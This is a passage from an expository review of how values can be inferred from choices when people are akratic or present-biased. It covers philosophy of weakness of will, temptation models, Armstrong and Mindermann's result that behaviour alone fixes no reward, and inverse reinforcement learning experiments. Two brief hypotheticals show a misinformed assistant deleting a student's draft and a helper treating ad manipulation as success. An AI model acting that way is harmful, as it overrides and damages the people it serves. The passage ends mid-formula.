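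The hero of Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn* is a difficult case for both accounts. Huck is travelling with his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He believes that Jim is someone else's property and that he ought to turn him in, but he protects him instead. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call this inverse akrasia. *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona* (Llobera, 2017) quotes their definition, in which the akratic act is better than the one the person's best judgement recommends.

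On Frankfurt's account, the answer depends on which desire Huck wants to win. If he wishes he were the sort of boy who could turn Jim in, his second-order volition favors the slave-owner. Watson might avoid this result, because he says that an attitude someone holds only because of her upbringing isn't one of her values, even if she expresses it in moral language and feels guilty when she acts against it. But his example is a person who avoids divorce although she no longer sees any justification for staying married, whereas Huck does think the rule about property is justified. If Huck would still defend the rule when calm, Watson's account makes it one of his values and his loyalty to Jim only something he wants.

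Arpaly draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks a person's best judgement is "just another belief" and can be wrong about that person's own reasons. Her example is Emily, who has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is restless and sad, and her talents don't suit the work, but she discounts all this whenever she reconsiders. If she quits on impulse, she acts against one belief but in line with many more of her beliefs and desires. (Till Grüne-Yanoff likewise proposes repairing inconsistent preferences by giving authority to those that connect with many others.) *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a stronger claim from Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, that following her best judgement can make a person significantly irrational when acting against it would be only a trivial lapse.

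Defenders of the traditional view reply that anyone who ignores her own conclusion has reasoned badly, however well things turn out. Huck may have reasoned badly, but that doesn't settle what he cares about. His friendship with Jim is better evidence of that than a conclusion he reached without considering the friendship. An observer who always sided with a person's stated judgement would therefore misjudge what Huck values.

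Always siding with the act would be just as wrong. Huck and Sam both do what they think they shouldn't, and readers readily credit Huck's act to his true self partly because they know he is right about Jim. Arpaly's test is whether the act fits the rest of the person's beliefs and desires, which doesn't depend on approving of the act. It favours Huck's loyalty and probably counts against Sam's drinking. But the test needs much more evidence than a single choice, and it may not show that only one side of the conflict is genuine. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves altogether.

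### Three smokers

Suppose three women each smoke twenty cigarettes a day, at the same times and at the same price. The first is contented, the second has present bias, and the third is akratic.

| Smoker | The night before | As she lights up | The next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Wants to smoke tomorrow | Thinks smoking is best | Has no regrets |
| Present-biased | Wants not to smoke tomorrow | Thinks smoking is best | Wishes she hadn't |
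| Akratic | Wants not to smoke tomorrow | Thinks not smoking is best | Wishes she hadn't |

An analyst who sees only how much the three women smoke has the same data for each. If he fits a Boltzmann-rational model to each woman's choices, he will conclude that all three value smoking equally.

A smoker who couldn't stop even if she tried might give the same answers as the akratic one. Philosophers disagree about how far addiction resembles akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nick Heather regards it as a special kind of akrasia, in which people consistently act against their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden argues against classing it as weakness of will, because many addicts put in an effort to abstain that would normally be enough to succeed, and they may keep taking a drug even when it gives them no pleasure. This dispute matters more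 for predicting whether the third smoker can quit than for working out whether she wants to.

To separate the smokers, an analyst can look at an earlier choice: which options each woman wants to have available later. In standard choice theory, extra options can't make a person worse off, because she can ignore them. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model someone who may prefer a smaller menu. Each option x has a value u(x), which is what it is worth to her without temptation, and a pull v(x), which is how strongly it tempts her. A menu A is worth

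W(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

She eventually picks the option x with the highest u + v. Her utility is u(x) minus the disutility of self-control, which is the pull v of the most tempting option on the menu minus v(x). If the menu has only one option, the two v terms cancel and the menu is worth u(x).

Suppose abstaining for a day has a value of 10 and no pull, while smoking has a value of 6. The table shows what each menu is worth if the pull of smoking is 3 or 5.

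| Menu | Pull of 3 | Pull of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain only | 10 | 10 |
| Abstain or smoke | 10 − 3 = 7: she abstains | 11 − 5 = 6: she smokes |
| Smoke only | 9 − 3 = 6 | 11 − 5 = 6 |

With a pull of 5, she would give up as much as 4 units of value to have no cigarettes within reach. With a pull of 3, she never smokes when she could abstain, but she would still give up 3 units to avoid having to resist. A sophisticated agent with ordinary present bias would give up nothing in the second case, because she gains nothing from removing an option she knows she will reject. So if someone would give up value to avoid a temptation she expects to resist, that suggests self-control itself is a burden to her.

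Some physical evidence suggests that self-control takes effort. Holton cites studies in which people who restrained their emotions, attention or thoughts had raised blood pressure and pulse. Other philosophers describe self-control as a skill that need not take effort, and a person who has mastered it might need almost none.

The analyst needs both kinds of choice to apply the model. What the person does on the day depends only on the sum u + v, so it can't show whether she smokes because she values smoking or because it tempts her. Her choices between menus with one option each show her ranking by u alone. But the model doesn't show that anyone acts against her judgement. With a pull of 5, resisting would leave her with 10 − 5 = 5, while giving in would leave her with 6. Once the cigarettes are in front of her, she could sincerely judge that smoking is best, given how hard it would be to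 resist.

### Regret, stated judgement and commitment

Regret suggests that a smoker isn't the contented one, but it doesn't show whether they are present-biased or akratic. The kind of regret may help, since Holton distinguishes regret over an option not taken from the regret, shame or guilt of someone who has abandoned a resolution. Timing can make any regret misleading, because regret often comes when the pleasure is over and the unpleasant effects remain. A woman who sensibly decided that a party was worth a tired morning may still wish at seven the next morning that she had stayed at home. Upbringing can also make guilt misleading. As Watson points out, people can feel guilty about things they judge to be perfectly all right.

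Asking a smoker for her judgement as she lights up could distinguish the second woman from the third, if she answers accurately. But she might say "I really ought to stop" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, meaning only that her doctor thinks so. Or she might talk herself into thinking that today is a bad day to quit, which would make an akratic smoker look present-biased. Alison McIntyre observes that the traditional view of akrasia gives people a perverse incentive to do this, because a person who adjusts her judgement to fit what she does escapes the charge of irrationality. McIntyre thinks it is usually better to give in with a clear head, and a smoker who does so also gives an observer better evidence.

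Paying for commitment is harder to fake than making a statement, which is free. If a smoker pays a friend to lock up her cigarettes, she probably isn't content with smoking, though she may just want to please her family. An observer learns less from a refusal to pay, since people generally pay little for commitment and a smoker who is naive about her self-control sees no need for it.

Even a sincere commitment shows only what a person wants to rule out in advance. If Huck had foreseen that he would protect Jim, he might have asked someone else to turn Jim in. Gul and Pesendorfer's model would then assign the higher commitment utility, u, to turning Jim in and treat Huck's loyalty to Jim as the temptation.

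## Why choices alone do not determine a reward

Choices, regrets and commitments can each fit more than one account of what a person values. Even an observer who knew what someone would do in every possible situation could not work out her reward function from that knowledge alone.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, describes a best case for the observer, who has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations and a computer with unlimited power. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it is still unsolved. A more accurate model of her behaviour wouldn't help, because the observer can already predict everything she does but needs to know which of her actions are mistakes, which the table doesn't show.

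### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things. Her reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. Her planner p is the map from a reward function to behaviour, so it contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. Together they produce her policy π, the full list of what she does in each situation:

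p(R) = π.

The observer knows π exactly and wants to recover R. Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is, so that p(R) = π. The proof is trivial, but it means that her behaviour rules out no reward function until the observer assumes something about her planner.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. One is the scale of the rewards, which is harmless because doubling every reward leaves the best action the same. Others disappear if the observer watches an optimal person in enough different environments. Watching more environments doesn't help when the person may be irrational, because a planner can be irrational in a different way in each one.

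A policy chosen for the wrong reward can perform badly under the true one. A policy's regret under a given reward function is how far it falls short of the best available policy. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if any reward function could be the true one, every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret under at least one of them.

Suppose a helper decides how many of twenty cigarettes a woman gets, and each is worth either +1 or −1 to her. The regret is 20 if he gives her all of them and they are worth −1 each, or if he gives her none and they are worth +1 each. If he gives her ten, the regret is 10 in both cases, and any other number could lead to more. The same argument gives the general result. Take the reward function with the largest gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies. Every policy is at least half that gap from either the best or the worst.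 Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, so every policy has a regret of at least half the gap under one of the two reward functions.

The theorem describes a worst case over every conceivable reward function. A helper who is sure that the person he is helping doesn't want to be in pain already knows more than the theorem assumes, but he didn't learn it from her policy.

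### Three degenerate explanations of a smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann identify three explanations that fit any policy but that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose a woman always smokes after dinner and never smokes in the car with her children.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her | What a helper who trusted it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same whatever the reward | 0 for every action | She wants nothing | Anything at all |
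| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for the alternative | She wants exactly what she does | Offer a cigarette after dinner and none in the car |
| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for the alternative | Everything she does is a mistake | Offer a cigarette in the car and none after dinner |

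Most people who knew her would look for another explanation, perhaps that she wants to stop smoking but can't resist after a meal. In that explanation, not smoking is worth 1 to her, and she picks the better action except after meals, when she picks the worse one. Reversing both parts gives a second explanation, in which not smoking is worth −1 to her, and she picks the worse action except after meals, when she picks the better one. She now loves smoking, but acts against her own wishes by refusing cigarettes except after meals. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no further observation of her choices could favour one over the other.

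### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They argue that the three degenerate explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

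1. Anyone with a program for a planner and a reward can turn it into a program for the policy by adding one instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone with a program for the policy can turn it into a program for a degenerate explanation by adding a few short instructions, such as "the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does" and "pick the action with the highest reward".
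3. So the degenerate explanations are close to the minimum length.

The mirror image of any explanation is about as simple as the original, because the two programs differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations fit any policy, and that the mirror image of any explanation fits any policy the original fits. Their results on simplicity are only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language. They prove these results for languages in which the added instructions are short, and argue that the instructions are short in any reasonable language. But what counts as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward, and the simplest explanation would then be the correct one.

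If each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. When explanations are nearly equal in length, the language the observer chooses to write them in could therefore determine which is most probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple account of human rationality.

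This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest description of what a person does might already describe how her mind works, including something like her values, and a reasonable explanation might then be only slightly longer. But even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor gives no reason to prefer the smoker's wish to quit over its mirror image, as long as the two are about equally simple.

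Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only complex planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy ones. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an explanation that combines the indifferent one in some situations with the greedy one in the rest could still meet this requirement.

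### When the observer knows the discount function

Even when an observer knows a person's planner, her reward can be too ambiguous for him to tell what would be best for her under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate find this for people who don't discount exponentially. Their observer knows how much weight she gives to each delay, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated, the three types that behaved differently in the gym example. He also knows the exact probability of everything she might do.

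The ambiguity arises because a noisy chooser's behaviour depends only on the differences in value between her options. If the observer raises the value he assigns to every option in one situation by the same amount, her predicted choices there do not change. He can then lower the reward for the action that leads to that situation to keep her predicted earlier choices the same. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour differ only by such adjustments.

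In an invented example, a woman can stay at home, which is worth 0, or go to a party. If she goes, she can lie in or get up early the next morning. She gives the next day a weight of 1/2.

| | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Going to the party | −1 | +4 |
| Lying in the next morning | +4 | −6 |
| Getting up early the next morning | +1 | −9 |
| Value of going, with her weight of 1/2 | −1 + 4/2 = +1 | 4 − 6/2 = +1 |
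| Value of going, with a weight of 0.9 | −1 + 3.6 = +2.6 | 4 − 5.4 = −1.4 |

Under A, the party is a chore, but she feels good the next day. Under B, she enjoys the party and then has a hangover. In both cases, going is worth 1 more to her than staying at home, and lying in is worth 3 more than getting up. She therefore makes every choice with the same probability under A as under B. But an adviser who corrected for her impatience by giving the next day a weight of 0.9 would recommend going to the party under A and staying at home under B.

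This ambiguity matters when the adviser infers a reward under one discount function and uses it with another, as he must to correct for her present bias. It would do no harm if he discounted as she does.

Skalse and Abate's Theorems 8 and 9 show how widely the problem applies in episodic environments, where every sequence of choices ends within a limited number of steps. Theorem 9 also requires that at least one of her choices affects which situation she is likely to reach next. Under these conditions, whatever her true reward function is, some other reward function leads to the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discounter gives a reward one step away the same weight as she does, which for the party-goer is exactly 1/2.

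Theorem 8 covers many of these exceptions but has a weaker conclusion. Two discount functions might agree about a delay of one step but differ about a longer one. For example, the party-goer might give a reward two days away a weight of 1/3, while the exponential discounter gives it 1/4. If the two functions differ at any delay that could occur given the number of situations, the ambiguity arises in at least one episodic environment, but not necessarily in all.

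The theorems don't show that the alternative reward function is plausible. An observer who knows that parties are usually fun and hangovers usually aren't would choose B. But this is knowledge about people in general, and he can't get it from the probabilities of her choices.

He could also look for choices with different delays. Suppose she can commit herself a day ahead, when she gives the party a weight of 1/2 and the morning after it a weight of 1/3. Under A, going is then worth −1/2 + 4/3, or about +0.83, so she would usually commit to going. Under B, it is worth 4/2 − 6/3 = 0, so she would be indifferent. This separates the two reward functions only if the party is worth the same to her whether or not she committed in advance. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed something similar for people who discount exponentially at a known rate and whose choices are noisy in a known way. Seeing such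 a person in two suitably different environments can be enough to recover her reward.

### Unknown discount factors in economics

Economists face a related problem when they model decisions about education, retirement or having children, because they usually have to infer both what people value and how much they discount the future. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove that an analyst can recover a unique set of utilities only after fixing three other things:

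- the discount factor,
- the distribution of the random changes in people's preferences,
- the value to them, now and later, of one option that serves as a reference.

However an analyst fixes the other parts of the model, such as the discount factor, some set of utilities fits the same choices. Manski showed that a discount factor of zero always fits, so someone who plans decades ahead can make the same choices as someone who ignores the future. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) observe that most earlier results that recover people's utilities assume the analyst knows everything else in the model.

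According to Abbring (2020), researchers usually fix the discount factor, the weight a person gives to the future, in advance. The main alternative is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that something affects a person's future without affecting what her options are worth to her now. Suppose the government announces that cigarettes will cost twice as much next year. If the announcement doesn't change how much a smoker enjoys today's cigarette, any change in how much she smokes today is evidence of how much weight she gives to the future. Abbring and Daljord found that such a restriction can still leave several possible discount factors. It also has testable implications, so the data may contradict it. But if the announcement makes the smoker feel guilty and enjoy today's cigarette less, the analyst will misjudge her patience.

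Present bias is just as hard to identify from the timing of choices. A person who puts off paying a parking fine may be procrastinating, or she may be waiting for a less busy day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider an analyst who knows the exact probability that someone will complete a task on each day before a deadline. They assume that her net benefit from doing it is drawn at random each day from the same distribution. If the probability never falls as the deadline approaches, then any degree of present bias and any long-run discount factor fit the data, whether she is sophisticated or fully naive about her bias.

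In one example, a driver has thirty days to pay a fine. A driver with no present bias and a driver who is present-biased (β = 0.8) and knows it face slightly different distributions of daily costs. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. Both have about a 73 per cent chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid already, so a rush at the deadline is poor evidence of present bias.

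Researchers often deal with this by assuming a particular distribution of costs and benefits. Heidhues and Strack test this approach on a person who has no present bias and five days to complete a task. Her payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The analyst knows their mean and variance, and knows that her long-run discount factor is 1, but he has to guess the shape of the distribution. If he treats her as sophisticated, he gets these estimates:

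| Assumed distribution | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.57 |

The normal distribution fits the data almost as well as the correct one, so someone who assumed it would be unlikely to notice the mistake with a realistic amount of data. Economists often use the extreme-value distribution because it makes the mathematics easier, but here it gives the worst estimate.

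The analyst can learn more by also asking the person each day how much she would pay for someone else to do the task immediately. If she has been waiting for a better day, the value of waiting must fall quickly as the deadline approaches, because fewer days are left. If she is impatient, it falls more slowly. Heidhues and Strack show how to work out which combinations of β and the long-run discount factor fit her answers, provided that she foresees her own behaviour and values each extra dollar equally. In the five-day example, the answers barely narrow down β. With twenty days, they identify it closely, but only if the analyst already knows the long-run discount factor. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider point out that Heidhues and Strack consider only a fixed environment with a single deadline, so changes in the deadline or the penalty might also help.

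With very rich data, an analyst can sometimes recover both a person's utility and how she discounts the future. Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, prove this for an investor who continually decides how much to spend and how much to hold in shares. The analyst must know what she would do at every date and level of wealth, and these choices must satisfy several technical conditions. Because he must also assume that she always follows the best plan for her preferences, the result doesn't show how to separate her utility or discounting from her mistakes.

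### Where the missing assumptions come from

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem of inferring values from choices to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

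The comparison fits some cases better than others. Whether the smoker wants to quit seems to be a fact about her, and "people usually try to get what they want" sounds like ordinary psychology. But no record of her choices can test that claim about people, because the anti-greedy explanation fits the same record. If she wants both to smoke and to quit, an observer who calls one desire a bias is also deciding which desire a helper should serve.

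Hardly anyone would dispute that people usually try to get what they want, and this assumption rules out the anti-greedy explanation. It doesn't rule out the greedy one, which makes the smoker perfectly rational. To exclude that, an observer might also assume that the value of a cigarette to her doesn't change between the dining room and the car without some reason. This second assumption needs care, because she has a good reason not to smoke near her children.

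But people disagree about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An engineer could avoid writing the assumptions down by training a system to imitate these human judgements, but would still have to decide whose judgements to use and assume that they were right about the person in question.

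The choice of assumption matters most when the helper can influence the person. Suppose the helper shows someone a manipulative advert and she buys the product. One explanation is that she is rational and wants the product whenever she has seen the advert. Another is that the advert overrode her wants without changing them. Both explanations fit everything she does, but a helper that accepted the first would count the manipulation as a success.

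Evidence about how a person reaches her decisions can distinguish between some explanations that fit her choices equally well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which beats anything he could hold except four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Both explanations fit the call, but they imply opposite rewards. An observer who could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner would conclude that she wanted the money.

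He would also have to know what the parts of her decision process represent. A variable called "probability of winning" in a computer program might represent something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels at all. Even a correct description of the process might not settle which part reflects what she values. If one process in the smoker's brain produces the craving and another produces the plan to quit, he could identify both and still not know which is the mistake. Christiano thinks that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone trying to help her wants to know.

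Asking her what she values is the simplest alternative, but the theorem applies to her answers too, because a complete table of her behaviour already includes them. The same answers are compatible with a planner that makes her tell the truth about her reward function and with one that makes her say the opposite. To learn anything from her answers, an observer has to assume that they are at least roughly accurate. This is a much weaker assumption than a full theory of her biases, and people make it about one another in almost every conversation. It is doubtful in the cases where her choices are also hardest to interpret, such as when she is talking herself into another cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann add that changes as trivial as the order of the questions can alter what people say about their own values. The observer then has to decide which of her answers to trust.

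A helper can avoid all these assumptions by only copying what the person does. A system that copied the smoker's shopping would need no view about what she values, but it would buy her cigarettes every week. Christiano points out that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only makes it possible to imitate them. He thinks simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

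## Inferring preferences with an explicit model of the bias

An observer can infer what a person values from her choices only if he assumes something about how she chooses. One approach is to make those assumptions explicit. If he thinks she discounts hyperbolically, he can build this into his model of her planning before he infers her rewards. Evans and colleagues built such a model for people who may be time-inconsistent, misinformed, or both.

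### Alice, Beth and the donut shops

The person in the model is Boltzmann-rational, with α in place of β as the measure of how reliably she picks the best option. The expected utility of taking action a in situation s is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k·d) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

U(s, a) is the action's value to her before discounting, d is how many steps away it is, and k is how strongly she discounts. The action leads to situation s′, where she expects to do a′. The equation is recursive because the value of a step depends on the steps she expects to take after it.

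When she acts, d is 0. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay they use to predict a′, which is one argument of one function in a computer program. The naive agent uses d + 1, as if she would still weigh everything the way she does now. The sophisticated agent uses 0, because she knows that the later moment will be the present when it comes.

Evans and colleagues apply the model to people looking for lunch on a small grid. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a place can be tempting at first and disappointing later. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes D2 and she ends up eating donuts there. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids D2 and reaches the café.

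An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. It sets k to 1 and ignores noise. Donuts are worth 12 on arrival and −9 a step later, a total of 3. The café is worth 6 on arrival and 6 a step later, a total of 12. Donut shop D1 is 3 steps from the start, in a different direction from the café, and donut shop D2 is 4 steps from the start. The café is 6 steps from the start by the route past D2, or 8 by a route that avoids both donut shops.

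| Where she is | Value of donuts | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | D1: 12/4 − 9/5 = 1.20 | Short route: 6/7 + 6/8 = 1.61. Long route: 6/9 + 6/10 = 1.27 |
| One step from D2 | D2: 12/2 − 9/3 = 3.00 | 6/4 + 6/5 = 2.70 |

Alice sets off for the café because 1.61 is more than 1.20, then turns in at D2 because 3.00 is more than 2.70. Beth foresees that she would also turn in at D2 if she took the short route. From the start, the donuts there are worth only 0.90 to her, so she takes the long route.

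An observer can use the same calculation to infer the café's value from the route someone takes. Suppose he knows everything except that value, which he assumes is split equally between arrival and the step after. From Alice's walk, he can infer that the café is worth between 9.0 and 13.3 in total. If it were worth less, she would have gone to D1, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past D2. From Beth's walk, he can infer that it is worth between 11.4 and 13.3.

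In practice the observer doesn't know the other quantities either. Evans and colleagues therefore jointly infer the utilities, the person's beliefs about which places are open, whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all, and the values of k and α. They start with a uniform prior for each. The result is a joint distribution, so it also shows how one conclusion depends on another. For example, Alice's walk implies either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the donuts.

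### Two lunches out of three

In one test, the same person chooses the donut chain in two episodes and the café in one. The model still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because in the second episode she took Beth's detour to reach it. This probability rises if the observer initially considers very noisy choices less likely. A model without time inconsistency implies that she prefers donuts and that the detour was noise.

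Evans and colleagues showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54 per cent said that she preferred the café. This is only weak support for the model. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, but if each person gave one answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is about 14, so people may be evenly split. Also, the 54 per cent is the share of people who chose the café, while the model's 59 per cent is a degree of confidence that she preferred it. If every judge had been 59 per cent sure of the café and had named the likelier answer, all 50 would have named the café. The result does count against the idea that people take the more frequent choice to be the preferred one, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts.

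In two other experiments, people were asked to explain the walks. In one, 120 people first saw two episodes that suggested a preference for the café, then rated four explanations of either Alice's or Beth's walk. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

In the other, 31 people saw Alice's walk and 40 saw Beth's. They saw no earlier episodes, were not told that the walker knew which places were open, and wrote their own explanations. For each walk, the three most common kinds of explanation were the three that the model scored highest. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations than time inconsistency, and the model scored them higher. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires,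 such as 11.4 to 13.3 for the café above.

These experiments show that the model's explanations of simple behaviour roughly match people's. They can't show that either set of explanations is right, because Alice and Beth are figures on a grid with no actual preferences to check. If people share a mistaken theory of temptation, a model built on the same theory will match their explanations. Assuming that people judge one another well is reasonable for choices about lunch, but Evans and colleagues say that further work should find a standard other than human judgement.

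### Two reward functions in one person

Apart from random slips, Alice always does what she finds best at the moment of choice. Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, comes closer to describing the akratic smoker by giving one person two reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. The person picks the action that maximizes system 2 reward minus a penalty for self-control. The penalty is the system 1 reward she gives up, multiplied by a number ψ. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation has a similar penalty, but in Peysakhovich's model the tempting option can be a long plan.

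In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut has a system 1 reward of 1 and a system 2 reward of −1, while kale has rewards of 0 and 1. If she eats now, the donut is worth −1 and kale is worth 1 − ψ, so she picks kale only if ψ is at most 2. If she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, each system discounts its own rewards, and she picks kale as long as ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, this limit is 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

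Peysakhovich simulated a dieter with a ψ of 5 on a grid with one donut and one smoothie, and sampled 50 walks from every starting square. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inferred that she likes donuts, because she eats the donut whenever she starts close to it. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer her a donut when, by system 2's standard, she would be better off with nothing. The two-system model correctly attributed the positive reward for donuts to system 1 alone.

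This success depended on the observer's assumptions and on the fitting method. Peysakhovich tested two versions of the dieter, which differed in whether system 1's rewards took account of the self-control she would exercise later. When the rewards did take account of it but the observer assumed they didn't, he went wrong just as ordinary IRL had. When he made the opposite mistake, he still inferred the right order of preference. Simple fitting methods that improve an answer step by step also tended to get stuck on very poor answers.

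### Learning the bias from data

In both models, a researcher has to name the bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn it instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner. Since any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything, they had to add assumptions:

- The person plans in the same way in similar environments.
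- Either the observer already knows her rewards in some tasks, or she is close to optimal.

If the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, he trains the network on those tasks, then uses it to infer her rewards in the others. If he assumes she is close to optimal, he first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit what she does.

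Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in small grid worlds. They scored each method by the reward someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives the results for hyperbolic discounters. The first three columns use a neural network as the planner, and the last uses an exact planning algorithm that assumes the person is optimal.

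| Simulated person | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumed near-optimal | Exact algorithm, assumed optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 74 | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Sophisticated | 77 | 92 | 88 | 97 |
| Naive, with noise | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 75 | 99 | 77 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the errors of a neural planner outweigh the benefit. Even for a perfectly rational person, replacing the exact algorithm with a network trained on known rewards cut the score from 98 to 87. The first two rows support this conclusion, but the last two don't, since the exact algorithm fails badly on noisy choices and the network trained on known rewards is almost perfect.

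But that version learned from 7,000 tasks in which the observer already knew the person's rewards. When someone is torn between cake and fruit, those rewards are what the observer is trying to infer. The other version doesn't need known rewards, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the person is close to optimal. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, its average score fell from 86 to 3. High scores are also fairly easy to get in these grids, because finding the single best square is often enough.

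### When the assumed bias is wrong

Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant trying to help her could then delete her draft so that she can do it again.

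In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured this kind of damage for eight simulated biases, including hyperbolic discounting, over-optimism and planning only a few steps ahead. When they treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, their inferences about her rewards could be worse than if they had ignored her behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. In many cases they did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. This is encouraging for present bias, because estimates of its strength vary widely. But each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have several.

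Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their rewards than rational behaviour would, if the observer knows about the bias. This was true of seven of the eight biases at one or more strengths, though many other strengths made inference harder. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching her revealed almost nothing about which one she had. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Watching her was about as informative as ruling out two of the four possibilities.

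Alice's lunch works the same way. Someone who doesn't discount and walks past D2 to the café shows only that the café is worth more to her than the donuts' total of 3. Because Alice gives in, the observer also learns an upper limit on the café's value to her, but only if he is right about her discounting.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in settings with a continuous range of actions, an observer can have a nearly perfect model of someone's behaviour and still infer a reward that is badly wrong. Their proof uses a contrived person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They also prove that if behaviour responds smoothly enough to rewards, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, this condition means that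 someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. They argue that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation task where it fails.

For shortsightedness, they bound the difference between the predicted and actual behaviour by a multiple of

|γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)),

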